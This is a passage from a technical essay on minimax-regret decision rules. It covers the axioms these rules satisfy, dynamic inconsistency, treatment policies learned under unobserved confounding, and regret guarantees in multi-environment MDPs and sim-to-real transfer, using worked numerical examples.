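| Adding the same amount to every payoff in one context (column linearity) | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Listing one context twice (column duplication) | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |

All three rules choose B over A at first, but each can be made to switch. Maximin switches to A if both options pay 10 more in context 2, for the same reason that an extra 100 changed its choice between left and right. Averaging prefers B by 5 to 4.5, but it switches to A, by 5 to about 4.67, if we split context 1 into two contexts with identical payoffs, such as odd and even dates. This sensitivity to how contexts are divided is a serious weakness when the list of contexts is somewhat arbitrary, as it often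 is for a large family of simulated environments.

No rule can satisfy all three axioms together with the ones the rules share. Take two options that pay (1, 0) and (0, 1). They differ only in their labels, so the agent must be indifferent. Listing the second context twice gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the agent must still be indifferent. Column linearity means that only the differences between the payoffs matter, so gaining 1 in one context always makes up for losing 1 in both of the others. The agent must therefore be indifferent between each option in this sequence and the next:

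(2, 2, 2), (3, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 1).

If adding options cannot change a ranking, the agent is still indifferent when all four are available. It must then be indifferent between receiving 2 in every context and receiving 1 in every context, which is absurd. Under minimax regret, neighbouring options tie when they are the only two available. But with all four available, their worst regrets are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the agent prefers the first option to the last.

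Someone who insists on the first and third axioms therefore has to give up column linearity, and that isn't the only drawback. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a simplified version of a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. If neither the labels nor the way we divide up the contexts can matter, and each pair of options has a fixed ranking, then the ranking can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. The agent must then be indifferent between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), although the second is never worse and is better in one context. Under minimax regret, the agent prefers the second when these are the only two options.

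### Defences of menu dependence

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give one set of axioms that only maximin satisfies and another that only minimax regret satisfies. The two sets share six axioms and differ in two. Maximin satisfies the full independence of irrelevant alternatives, while minimax regret satisfies a weaker version, in which adding an option cannot change the ranking of the others if, in each context, some existing option does at least as well as the new one. This version does not apply to C, because C does better than every existing option in context 1.

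In return, minimax regret satisfies a stronger axiom about risks the agent cannot avoid. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets to choose between A and B. If the coin lands tails, the agent receives 0 in context 1 and 10 in context 2. A maximin agent that must choose before the toss will choose A, which has expected payoffs of 3 and 6.5, over B, which has 2 and 8. If it can wait until the coin lands heads, it will choose B. A minimax-regret agent chooses B either way, because the payoff on tails is the same for both options and so adds no regret.

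The result holds only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different contexts overlap. If every payoff in a boom is higher than every payoff in a recession, for instance, the axioms for either rule also permit a rule that ignores one of the two contexts.

Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye have each derived a more general rule from axioms, in which the agent minimises its largest expected regret over a set of priors. Halpern and Leung explain that this is the same as maximising expected value if the set contains one prior, and as ordinary minimax regret if it contains every prior. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye uses violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a single prior does not capture.

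In the example with A, B and C, suppose the agent knows only that the probability of context 1 is between 0.45 and 0.70. Without C, it chooses B, because the largest expected regrets are 1.65 for A and 1.40 for B. Adding C makes them 3 for A, 3.5 for B and 3.3 for C, so the agent switches to A. Evidence about the probability can remove this reversal. If it narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent chooses B with or without C.

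Manski argues that an agent's choices need not be consistent across different sets of options, because the agent wants to make "a reasonable choice from the choice set that he actually faces". He concludes that any rule is rational if it respects dominance, meaning that it never picks an option when another is certain to be at least as good and might be better.

This is a good reply when circumstances fix the menu, for example when a regulator has approved exactly two treatments. It is less convincing when someone can choose the menu. An adviser who wanted the agent to choose A over B could get that result by proposing C, knowing the agent would reject it.

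The minimax regret choice between policies depends on which policies the benchmark includes, and some of these may be policies the agent cannot follow. Suppose a robot can follow policies A and B but lacks the sensor that C requires. B is better if the designer measures regret against only A and B, but A is better if the benchmark also includes C. The same issue arises in machine learning when researchers measure regret against the best model in a class, because enlarging the class can change which of the original models has the lowest worst-case regret. A worst-case regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policies are in the benchmark.

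### Plans that the agent later abandons

In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) describe a student who has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy, and studying affects her result only if it is hard. The numbers below are illustrative but satisfy the conditions in their example. Playing is worth 4 today and 2 tomorrow. If the exam is hard, she gains 8 by studying on both days and loses 3 by not studying at all.

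| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Worst regret today | Worst regret tomorrow among remaining plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 8 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Play, study | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Play, play | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Today the best plan is to play and then study, so she plays. By tomorrow she can no longer study on both days, and the best payoff available on a hard exam has fallen from 8 to 4. The worst regret is now 2 for studying and 1 for playing, so she plays again. She ends up with a plan she rejected the day before, even though she has learned nothing new about the exam.

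Halpern and Leung show that she can avoid this by keeping forgone options in the benchmark. If she still compares her payoff with the 8 she could have earned, studying tomorrow has a worst regret of 4 and playing has a worst regret of 5, so she studies. They prove that this always works if the agent learns nothing along the way. Each remaining plan keeps the worst regret it had at the start, so a plan that was best then is still best.

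An agent that ignores options that are no longer available can end up abandoning its own plan, though many decision theorists consider it irrational to care about such options. Halpern and Leung describe two problems that are identical after the first step but have different best plans at the outset. An agent that only looks ahead must make the same choice in both, so it will abandon its plan in at least one.

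The student could also commit today to studying tomorrow, which would limit her worst regret to 4 without changing how she measures it. Predicting her own behaviour is not enough. If she knows that playing today means she will also play tomorrow, she has to choose between studying on both days, with a worst regret of 6, and playing on both, with a worst regret of 5. She will play on both days, as she would have without foresight.

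Foresight does change the outcome in another of Halpern and Leung's examples. A diner is allergic to either MSG or basil but does not know which. The plan with the lowest worst regret is to go to a Chinese restaurant and order plain rice. Once the diner is there, the Italian restaurant is no longer an option. Stir-fry then has a worst regret of 2 and rice has one of 3, so the diner orders the stir-fry, which contains MSG. A diner who foresees this will go to the Italian restaurant.

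### When information arrives along the way

Even when forgone options stay in the benchmark, an agent that learns something before it finishes can still reverse its choice. In the earlier left-right choice, with gaps of 10 and 4 and a signal that is right four times out of five, the best plan made before the signal has a worst regret of about 1.54. An agent that reapplies minimax regret after the signal abandons that plan and goes left with probability 5/7 whatever the signal was, which raises its worst regret to 2.86.

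The choice reverses even though the agent's options are the same, because the agent starts again with only the list of possible contexts and discards the evidence about which one is more likely.

Halpern and Leung propose giving each hypothesis a weight and reducing it when the evidence counts against that hypothesis. The agent multiplies each regret by its weight before taking the maximum. A signal pointing to context 1 is four times as likely in context 1 as in context 2, so context 2 gets a weight of 1/4. The agent then minimises the larger of the two weighted regrets, 10(1 − p) and p, which gives p = 10/11. After the other signal, the same method gives p = 5/13. Judged before the signal arrives, these choices have a worst regret of about 1.96, which is much better than 2.86, but the agent would do better still by committing to the original plan.

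The weights can also reverse the choice of the robot with the cupcakes. Before the extra bet is available, the robot opens the container to count the broken cupcakes. If a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The weighted worst regret of continuing then drops from 10,000 to about 3,850, below the 4,999 for counting, so the robot continues.

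An agent that maximises expected value under a single prior never has these reversals. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993 that, under fairly weak assumptions, no other kind of agent can avoid them. Halpern and Leung show that minimising regret violates one of those assumptions, so an agent that minimises regret can be consistent with more than one prior. To be consistent, it must keep forgone options in the benchmark, and its set of beliefs must be rectangular. Roughly, this means that if the agent considers some forecasts of the signal possible, and some beliefs possible after each signal, it also considers every combination of them possible. Hayashi found that if the benchmark leaves out forgone options, a consistent agent must have a single prior at every stage after the first.

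The noisy-signal example does not satisfy rectangularity. Adding beliefs until it did would make the agent consistent, but only because the agent would plan from the start to go left with probability 5/7 after either signal. Its worst regret in the original two contexts would be 2.86 again, so it would lose the benefit of the signal.

A designer can avoid these reversals by choosing the whole policy in advance and having the agent follow it without replanning. This preserves the guarantee on worst-case regret, but the designer may need to refine the objective to settle what the policy does after observations that do not affect the overall maximum regret.

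## Treatment rules based on patients' features when a cause was not recorded

A hospital's treatment policy specifies in advance how to treat patients with each combination of recorded features, such as age and blood pressure. The hospital can learn this policy from past records, but the doctors in those records may have based their choices partly on things nobody wrote down. If one of those things also affected recovery, a problem statisticians call unobserved confounding, the hospital cannot determine from the records how well the treatment works, however many patients they cover.

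### Records that fit opposite effects

Suppose that among patients with the same recorded features, doctors treated half. Of the treated patients, 70% recovered, compared with 50% of the others. If the doctors' choices were as good as random, treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points.

But suppose half of these patients had mild disease and half had severe disease. The records do not mention severity, and the doctors treated 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. The following recovery rates would then produce exactly the same records:

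| | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 90% |
| Severe | 30% | 40% |

Most treated patients had mild disease, so 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of all treated patients recovered. Most untreated patients had severe disease, and 50% of all untreated patients recovered. Treatment appears to help, but it lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both mild and severe cases. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. Observing what happened to patients whom doctors chose to treat is not enough to determine what would happen if the hospital assigned the treatment.

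Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give the example of hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies suggested that it protected women from coronary heart disease, and doctors began prescribing it for that purpose. In the Women's Health Initiative's observational study, women who took hormones had 40–50% less heart disease. The parallel randomised trial had to stop giving hormones early because heart disease had risen dangerously among the women who received them.

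### Bounding the effect for each type of patient

Each causal model that fits the records is a context, and the hospital must assume some limit on how far these contexts can differ. A common assumption is Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model (2006), which limits how strongly the unrecorded factor could have influenced doctors' choices.

The odds of treatment are the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it. The model assumes that, for patients with recorded features x and any value u of the unrecorded factor,

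1/Λ ≤ (odds of treatment given x and u) / (odds of treatment given x) ≤ Λ.

If Λ = 1, the unrecorded factor had no influence on treatment. In the example, the odds are 1 overall, 4 for mild cases and 1/4 for severe ones, so Λ must be at least 4 to allow for this explanation.

Λ also limits how different the treated and untreated patients can be. If everyone received the treatment, any outcome would be at most Λ times as common in one group as in the other. With Λ = 4, at least 70%/4 = 17.5% of the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment. At least 30%/4 = 7.5% would not have, so their recovery rate could be at most 92.5%. Averaging these rates with the 70% in the treated half gives an overall recovery rate under treatment of between 44% and 81%. The same calculation for no treatment gives 31% to 69%. The effect of treatment is therefore between −25 and 50 percentage points.

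Jin, Xu and colleagues prove in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) that such intervals are sharp, meaning that the records and Λ imply nothing narrower. The extremes for different types of patient can also occur together, so one type's worst case does not rule out another's.

### The minimax-regret rule

Let the effect for one type of patient lie between L and U, and let p be the share the hospital treats. If L is at least zero, it should treat everyone of that type, and if U is at most zero, it should treat no one. Otherwise, the earlier formula for two actions, with U and −L as the gaps, gives

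p = U/(U − L), where the worst regret is −LU/(U − L).

Jin and colleagues prove that applying this to each type separately gives the minimax-regret rule when the hospital may use any rule based on the recorded features.

Solving each type separately is better justified here than it was for the coloured lamp, because every context includes an effect for every type of patient, and the hospital's regret is an average over those types. A poor choice for any type therefore raises the hospital's worst regret.

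If the hospital has to treat all patients of a type alike and cannot randomise, treating them risks a loss of −L and withholding treatment risks a loss of U. It should treat them if U is larger than −L, which means that the midpoint of the interval is above zero. In the example, this midpoint rule treats everyone at every value of Λ, while the minimax-regret share falls as Λ rises:

| Λ | Possible effect | Minimax-regret share | Worst regret | Worst regret if everyone is treated |
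|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 to 0.33 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.08 to 0.40 | 84% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | −0.25 to 0.50 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| No limit | −0.40 to 0.60 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, derive a midpoint rule for deciding whom to treat. They value treatment differently for patients who benefit and patients who do not, so the hospital needs to know what share benefits. Even a randomised trial may give only a range for that share, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If 70% recover with treatment and 50% without, the share who recover only because of it could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. If one patient's benefit offsets treating three who do not benefit, treatment is worthwhile when that share exceeds 25%. The midpoint of the range is 35%,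 so the hospital should treat.

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2026) covers more than two treatments. It scores each treatment by the highest possible average outcome of any alternative minus the treatment's own lowest possible average outcome, and the treatment with the lowest score is best. The intervals of possible average outcomes come from an instrument, which is something that affects the treatment patients receive but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes, such as random assignment in a trial where some patients do not comply. A rule's average score can exceed its true average loss by at most the combined width of the intervals, so a stronger instrument, which narrows them, makes the score more accurate. In simulations, the learned rules were closer to the ideal rule than those of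 existing methods.

Regret is never negative, but the score can be when one treatment is certain to be best. This difference does not affect which rule is best when the hospital can choose separately for each type, but it can when one simple rule has to cover several types.

### What a simpler rule costs

Hospitals often want simple rules because staff can follow them more easily or because using certain features would seem unfair. Suppose half of the patients are younger, with a treatment effect between −0.1 and 0.3, and half are older, with an effect between −0.3 and 0.2. The minimax-regret rule treats 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the younger patients and 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the older ones. The worst-case regret is 0.075 for the younger patients and 0.12 for the older ones, for an average of 0.0975.

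Now suppose the hospital must treat the same share of both groups. If treatment raises recovery by 0.3 among younger patients and lowers it by 0.3 among older ones, the gains and losses cancel whatever share the hospital treats. Treating only the younger patients would have gained 0.15 on average, so the worst-case regret is at least 0.15 relative to the best rule that may use age. Any share from 40% to 75% achieves this minimum. The restriction raises the largest possible loss from about 98 recoveries per 1,000 patients to 150.

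The hospital could instead measure regret against the best rule that treats both groups alike. The context that caused the problem then produces no regret, because no such rule gains anything in it. Only the average effect matters, and it lies between −0.2 and 0.25. Treating 0.25/0.45 = 56% of patients minimizes the worst-case regret, which is then 0.11.

| Rule | Younger patients treated | Older patients treated | Worst regret against the best age-based rule | Worst regret against the best shared rule |
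|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | 75% | 40% | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| All or none within each group | 100% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| One shared share | 56% | 56% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Restricting the benchmark lowers the reported regret of the shared share from 0.15 to 0.11 without helping any patient. It can also change which shared share is best. If the lowest possible effect among older patients were −0.25, the best shared share would be 75% against the age-based benchmark but 59% against the shared benchmark.

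Researchers use both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compare a restricted class of rules with the best unrestricted rule, while Jin and colleagues' general result compares rules with the best one in the same class. The age-based benchmark is more informative for a hospital deciding whether to collect or use a feature, because it includes the loss from ignoring that feature. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) reports simulations in which the best policy's worst-case regret was 0.047, 0.036 or 0.025, depending on which of three benchmark policies the calculation used.

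### Using current practice as the benchmark

Kallus and Zhou measure regret against a baseline such as the current standard of care. They choose the rule with the best worst-case improvement on the baseline. Keeping the baseline always has zero regret by this measure, so the chosen rule is never worse than the baseline in any context the model allows, apart from errors due to limited data.

Jin and colleagues show that when any rule is allowed, this means the hospital treats a type if its whole interval is positive, withholds treatment if the whole interval is negative, and otherwise keeps the baseline. In the example with younger and older patients, both intervals include zero, so the hospital keeps its current practice. If it currently treats nobody, its worst regret against the best age-based rule is 0.25. This approach suits a hospital that needs strong evidence before it changes its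 practice, but it can miss large benefits.

This objective and maximising the worst-case value can lead to different rules, although Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) call them equivalent in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. In the first example with Λ = 4, the recovery rate could be as low as 0.44 with treatment and 0.31 without it, so maximising the worst-case value means treating everyone. If the baseline is to treat nobody, the best rule under this objective is also to treat nobody, because the effect of treatment might be negative. The two objectives agree if the baseline's value is known exactly, as it is for the doctors' existing choices, since the records contain their average outcome.

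Hess and colleagues say Kallus and Zhou's bounds are sharp for regret against a baseline, but Jin and colleagues say they are too wide, because Kallus and Zhou require the possible treatment probabilities to match the observed treatment rates only across the whole sample. Jin and colleagues require them to match within every type of patient, which excludes more contexts and makes the resulting rule less cautious. Their argument is convincing because the records contain the treatment rate for each type.

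### Results from simulations and real records

The main methods in Hess et al. and Jin et al. maximise the worst-case value or the worst-case improvement on a baseline, so their results are only indirect evidence about minimax regret. Both estimate the bounds in a way that limits the effect of errors in the underlying statistical models.

Hess and colleagues' estimator has the lowest variance among unbiased estimators in large samples. They prove that, with high probability, a policy's true value is no worse than the estimated bound, apart from an error that shrinks as the sample grows. This holds only if Λ is large enough, and the policy may still not be the best one for the true context.

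They tested the method on simulated data in which they controlled the strength of the confounding, and gave both robust methods the correct Λ. The table shows how much each learned policy improved on choosing treatments at random:

| True Λ | Standard method assuming no confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
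| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Guarding against confounding reduced performance when the confounding was mild, but helped considerably when it was strong.

Jin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed class of rules, the gap between their learned rule's worst-case value and the best worst-case value in the class shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records. They call this gap regret, but it includes only the loss from having limited records, not the loss from the unrecorded factor.

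The study applied the method to 9,223 applicants in a US job-training trial, about 23% of whom did not follow their assignment. The rule learned under the assumption of no confounding selected nearly everyone for training. With Λ = 2, the maximin rule selected only people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. With Λ at 2.5 or above, it selected about 4.6% of applicants. The rule that maximised worst-case improvement selected almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5. A minimax-regret rule that used the trial's random assignment as an instrument selected about 96%.

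Jin and colleagues consider assigning 96% of applicants to training too high a share to be useful for targeting. The high share alone does not show that the rule is wrong, since training may well help most applicants. When Jin and colleagues added a third option, letting applicants decide for themselves, the maximin rule assigned 98.5% of applicants to it at Λ = 1.5. The average outcome of letting people choose is already in the records, so this option has no uncertain worst case.

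The second application concerned 3,826 children and Head Start, a US preschool programme for low-income families. The rule that assumed no confounding assigned no children to Head Start. With Λ = 3.6, the maximin rule assigned 7.61% of the children, mainly those from poorer families whose mothers had low test scores. There was no trial of these assignments to check whether the change would help.

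*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) tests a related method for trials in which some people do not take the treatment they are assigned. With 2,000 simulated people and Λ = 5, the best linear rule had a worst-case value of 2.884. Three methods that maximised an estimated worst-case value fell short of this by 0.017 to 0.036 on average, while a method that did not allow for the unrecorded differences fell short by 0.084.

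### Choosing a limit that the records cannot check

All these guarantees depend on Λ, but the records in the first example fit Λ = 1 as well as they fit Λ = 4. A hospital that assumes Λ = 1.5 treats everyone and expects no regret, but its regret is 0.1 if severity influenced the doctors as described. A hospital that assumes Λ = 4 treats two thirds of the patients, and its regret in the same case is 0.067, well below its guaranteed maximum of 0.17.

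One response, which Hess and colleagues describe, is to find the smallest Λ that would change the conclusion. In the example, the interval first includes zero at Λ = 5/3, so doctors can consider whether something missing from the records could have raised the odds of treatment by two thirds. The hospital must still choose Λ, but this question is easier to discuss than the size of an unknown treatment effect.

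Jin and colleagues got their figure of 3.6 for Head Start by removing each recorded feature in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds changed. Family income had the largest influence, but an unrecorded factor could matter more. They also used the 95th percentile of the changes, so removing income changed the odds by more than 3.6 for about one child in twenty, although the sensitivity model requires the limit to hold for everyone.

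For the job-training data, they chose Λ by comparing the bounds it gives with those from the instrument. This uses evidence from outside the sensitivity model, but anyone with a good instrument could use the instrument's bounds directly.

Setting Λ too high may do less harm than setting it too low. Hess and colleagues found that, when the true value was 7, their method still beat the standard one with Λ set to 100. They also took data from a randomised stroke trial with four treatment options, removed some patients based on their blood pressure, and then deleted the blood-pressure variable. Their method did best at Λ = 24, although with four equal groups this selection would change the odds of any treatment by a factor of only about three. The Λ that gives the best policy can therefore be far from the true strength of the confounding, and a hospital without a trial would have no direct way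 to find that Λ.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) avoids Λ by combining several datasets. It uses instruments and recorded proxies for the missing factor to identify the effects themselves. This instead requires assumptions about how these variables relate to the missing factor and which causal relationships stay the same across datasets.

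The hospital can also produce better records through Manski's adaptive diversification. If it randomly chooses which patients of each uncertain type to treat, and they comply, the unrecorded factor no longer influences who is treated, so the hospital can estimate the effect without assuming a value for Λ.

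## Guessing the majority card: contexts that can be told apart by acting

A hospital that assigns treatments at random accepts some losses now to find out which context it is in. An agent that takes many actions in the same context can often find this out within a single episode. Its worst-case regret then depends on how quickly its actions reveal the context and how much reward it gives up by taking them.

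Bordais and Raskin (2026) study problems of this kind in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. A multi-environment MDP has several sets of these probabilities, one for each context. The agent still sees the state and knows the probabilities for each context, but it does not know which context it is in.

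### Drawing before guessing

In the example card game, a deck contains two types of card, with twice as many of one as of the other, and the player has to guess which type is in the majority. Before guessing, the player may draw a card at random, look at it and put it back, any number of times. Each draw shows a type 1 card with probability 2/3 in context 1, where type 1 is in the majority, and 1/3 in context 2, where type 2 is.

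A player who knew the context would always win, so regret in either context is the probability of a wrong guess. Without drawing, the best the player can do is toss a coin, for a worst-case regret of 1/2. With one draw, it can guess the type it saw, which is wrong a third of the time. With three draws, it can guess the type that came up more often, which is wrong if at least two of the three cards come from the minority:

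3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or about 0.26.

The error is 51/243, about 0.21, after five draws and 0.056 after 21. For any odd number of draws n it is at most (8/9)^(n/2), so the player can make its regret as small as it likes. The regret never reaches zero, because any finite run of cards can be misleading. Strictly speaking, this game has no minimax-regret policy, because any policy that stops could do better by drawing more, and the player can't win without stopping to guess.

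The player can use fewer draws on average by stopping when one type leads by m cards, rather than after a fixed number of draws. Its guess is then wrong with probability 1/(2^m + 1) in either context. A lead of three takes seven draws on average and gives an error of 1/9, which is lower than the error after a fixed 11 draws.

A player with a prior updates it after each card. Suppose it starts out thinking that context 2 has probability 3/4, and then draws card 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of context 2 becomes

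(3/4 × 2/3) / (3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3) = 6/7.

If it draws card 1 instead, the probability falls to 3/5. The player would guess card 2 in both cases, so a single draw doesn't improve its chance of winning. A second draw helps, because drawing card 1 twice would make context 1 more likely than context 2. With two draws, the player's chance of winning rises from 3/4 to 7/9.

An action is informative if its probabilities of leading to each next state differ between contexts. Bordais and Raskin prove that, under any policy, if the agent takes enough informative actions, then with high probability its belief in at least one context falls close to zero. The agent therefore only needs to be able to keep taking such actions.

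### When any draw may be the last

In another version of the game, each draw forces the player to guess immediately with probability α. Drawing again carries no penalty and cannot make the guess worse, so the best policy is to keep drawing until the game forces a guess, then choose the type that came up more often, or toss a coin if there is a tie.

| α | Average number of draws | Worst-case regret |
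|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.311 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.185 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.036 |

The player can no longer reduce its regret below these figures. The policy is Bayes-optimal when both contexts are equally likely, and its regret is the same in both, so it meets Wald's condition for a minimax policy. When α is small, the irreducible regret is about 4α.

The average number of draws overstates how well the player can do. With α = 0.1, the player sees ten cards on average, but its regret is 0.185, compared with 0.145 for a player guaranteed ten. Many games end after one or two cards, and these games account for much of the error.

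### The lowest value over all priors

The main theorem connecting the two ways of judging a policy is

best worst-case success = lowest Bayes-optimal success over all priors.

Suppose the player draws only one card, from a deck that is 80% card 1 in context 1 and 60% card 2 in context 2. Guessing the type drawn succeeds with probability 0.8 in context 1 and 0.6 in context 2. The player can raise the lower probability by sometimes guessing card 2 after drawing card 1. If it does so one time in six, it succeeds with probability 2/3 in both contexts.

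Now suppose the player has a prior that gives context 1 probability q. Its best policy and chance of winning are as follows:

| Prior on context 1 | Best policy | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Always guess card 2 | 1 − q |
| 1/3 to 3/4 | Guess the type drawn | 0.6 + 0.2q |
| Above 3/4 | Always guess card 1 | q |

The chance of winning is lowest at q = 1/3, where it is 2/3, the same as the best worst-case success. So q = 1/3 is the least favourable prior, here for an agent that sees something before it chooses.

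Bordais and Raskin prove the theorem in two steps. They first apply a version of von Neumann's minimax theorem to players who pick a complete strategy at random before the game starts. They then show that a player who randomises move by move can match such a player's chance of winning in every context. To imitate a coin toss between two strategies, the player weights each one by how likely it was to have produced the actions so far. The probabilities of the observations cancel out, so the player can calculate these weights without knowing the context.

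The theorem applies to a finite set of contexts and to parity objectives, a broad class of win-or-lose goals for play that may go on forever. Examples are reaching a certain state and returning to it infinitely often. The theorem also gives a way to calculate the best worst-case success. Moving a small amount of probability from one context to another changes the Bayes-optimal success by at most that amount, so one can solve the problem for a fine grid of priors and take the lowest result. This needs at most exponential memory in the size of the problem, down from doubly exponential for the previous method.

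*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) extends the connection to agents that cannot fully observe the state either. It converts a set of possible models into one problem in which an opponent chooses the agent's starting belief, and proves that the worst-case value stays the same.

These theorems concern maximin policies. In the card game, maximin and minimax regret agree because an informed player would win with certainty in both contexts. They can disagree if the benchmarks differ, as they did in the left-right choice. If the casino honoured only half of all correct guesses in context 2, the best possible worst-case success would be 1/2. A player who identified the context but then tossed a coin in context 1 would almost achieve this, but would have regret of about 1/2 in context 1. Bongole and colleagues proved the relevant equality for regret, for agents with a fixed number of steps.

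### From the average to every context

Bordais and Raskin also show that, for any prior that gives every context positive weight, the agent can get its average success arbitrarily close to 1 exactly when it can get its success in every context arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof uses a bound on average success to bound success in each context. Let d be the smallest weight in the prior. If average success falls short of 1 by at most d × ε, then success in each context falls short by at most ε, because a larger shortfall in any one context would by itself push the average shortfall above d × ε. For example, with ten equally likely contexts, an average success of 99% guarantees at least 90% in each.

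The guarantee is weak when a context has a very small weight. An agent can succeed 99.9% of the time on average and still fail every time in a context with a weight of 1/1,000. This is one reason average-case training can go wrong in rare contexts.

The same argument works for regret, even when the benchmarks differ. If average regret is r, regret in each context is at most r/d. In the original left-right choice with equal weights, d is 1/2 and the policy that always goes left has an average regret of 2. The bound is 2/(1/2) = 4, which equals the policy's regret in context 2. The bound guarantees small regret in every context only when average regret is small compared with d, which no policy can achieve in the left-right choice.

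### A fork with no way back

The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a problem in which drawing more cards would not help, because the agent has to commit first. In one context, going left on the first move leads to Heaven and going right leads to Hell, and in the other context the directions are reversed. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and can never leave either.

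This is the left-right choice with equal gaps, so the best the agent can do is toss a coin. Its worst-case regret is half the available reward, however long the episode lasts. The agent learns which context it is in as soon as it moves, but by then it can no longer use that knowledge.

The essay uses this case to explain what it means for a set of contexts to be learnable. A set is learnable if some family of policies, one for each time horizon, has a regret per step that approaches zero in every context as the horizon grows. The card game with free draws meets this standard if we measure regret per game and let the number of draws grow. Heaven and Hell do not meet it, because an action there has permanent consequences. An action of this kind is called a trap.

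A set with irreversible actions can still be learnable if the agent can learn enough before taking one. Suppose the agent can draw from a deck before its irreversible choice of path, each draw takes one step, and each card correctly identifies the path to Heaven two times out of three. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the agent can draw until one path leads by eight cards. This takes about 24 steps on average and leads to Hell one time in 257, so the total regret is about 28. In an episode of a million steps, waiting for a lead of 18 gives a regret of about 58, so the regret roughly doubles when the episode is a thousand times as long.

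Learnability is guaranteed if the agent can always undo its mistakes. In a communicating environment, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with certainty. Any set of communicating environments with finitely many states is learnable, even if the agent only partly observes the state. This condition is not necessary, as the fork with the deck shows.

The essay also gives a version of the average-to-every-context result for regret. When the set of contexts is finite or countably infinite and the prior gives each context positive weight, average regret approaches zero if and only if regret approaches zero in each context. If the set is learnable, a Bayes-optimal agent will therefore learn it under any such prior, though a poor prior may slow learning.

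When the set of contexts is infinite, this is weaker than a guarantee on the largest regret. Suppose a door opens for one of infinitely many passwords and then pays 1 per step. An agent that tries the passwords in order will eventually find the right one, so its regret per step approaches zero in every context. But for any fixed horizon, there are passwords it will not reach in time, and in those contexts it misses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

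All of these results also assume that the true context is in the set. The essay describes an agent that expects its observations to be independent random draws, as in a casino. Its policy takes a bad action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between two values. This does almost no harm in any context the agent expects, because the pattern soon breaks. But in an environment that always alternates, the agent takes the bad action forever. Similarly, a card player who waits for a lead of two would never guess if a cheating dealer alternated the two types of card.

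### How different the contexts must be

Engineers often train robots in simulation using domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction between episodes. They hope that the real world will resemble one of the simulated contexts. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) bound the sim-to-real gap, their term for the trained policy's regret in the real context.

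They assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average value over M equally likely contexts, one of which matches the real world. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. Without that second assumption, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps H, as it does at the fork. With it, the regret is at most of the order

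D√(M³H log(MH)).

When H is large, taking 100 times as many steps raises √H tenfold, so the bound on regret per step falls to about a tenth. No policy can avoid √H growth in general, because for any policy Chen and colleagues construct a set of contexts in which its worst regret is at least of order √(DMH).

The √H comes from contexts that are very similar. If two contexts have different best actions, but choosing the wrong one adds only 1/√H of regret per step, the agent may need about H steps to tell them apart. By then its regret is about √H. The agent would notice a much larger difference sooner, and a much smaller one would hardly matter.

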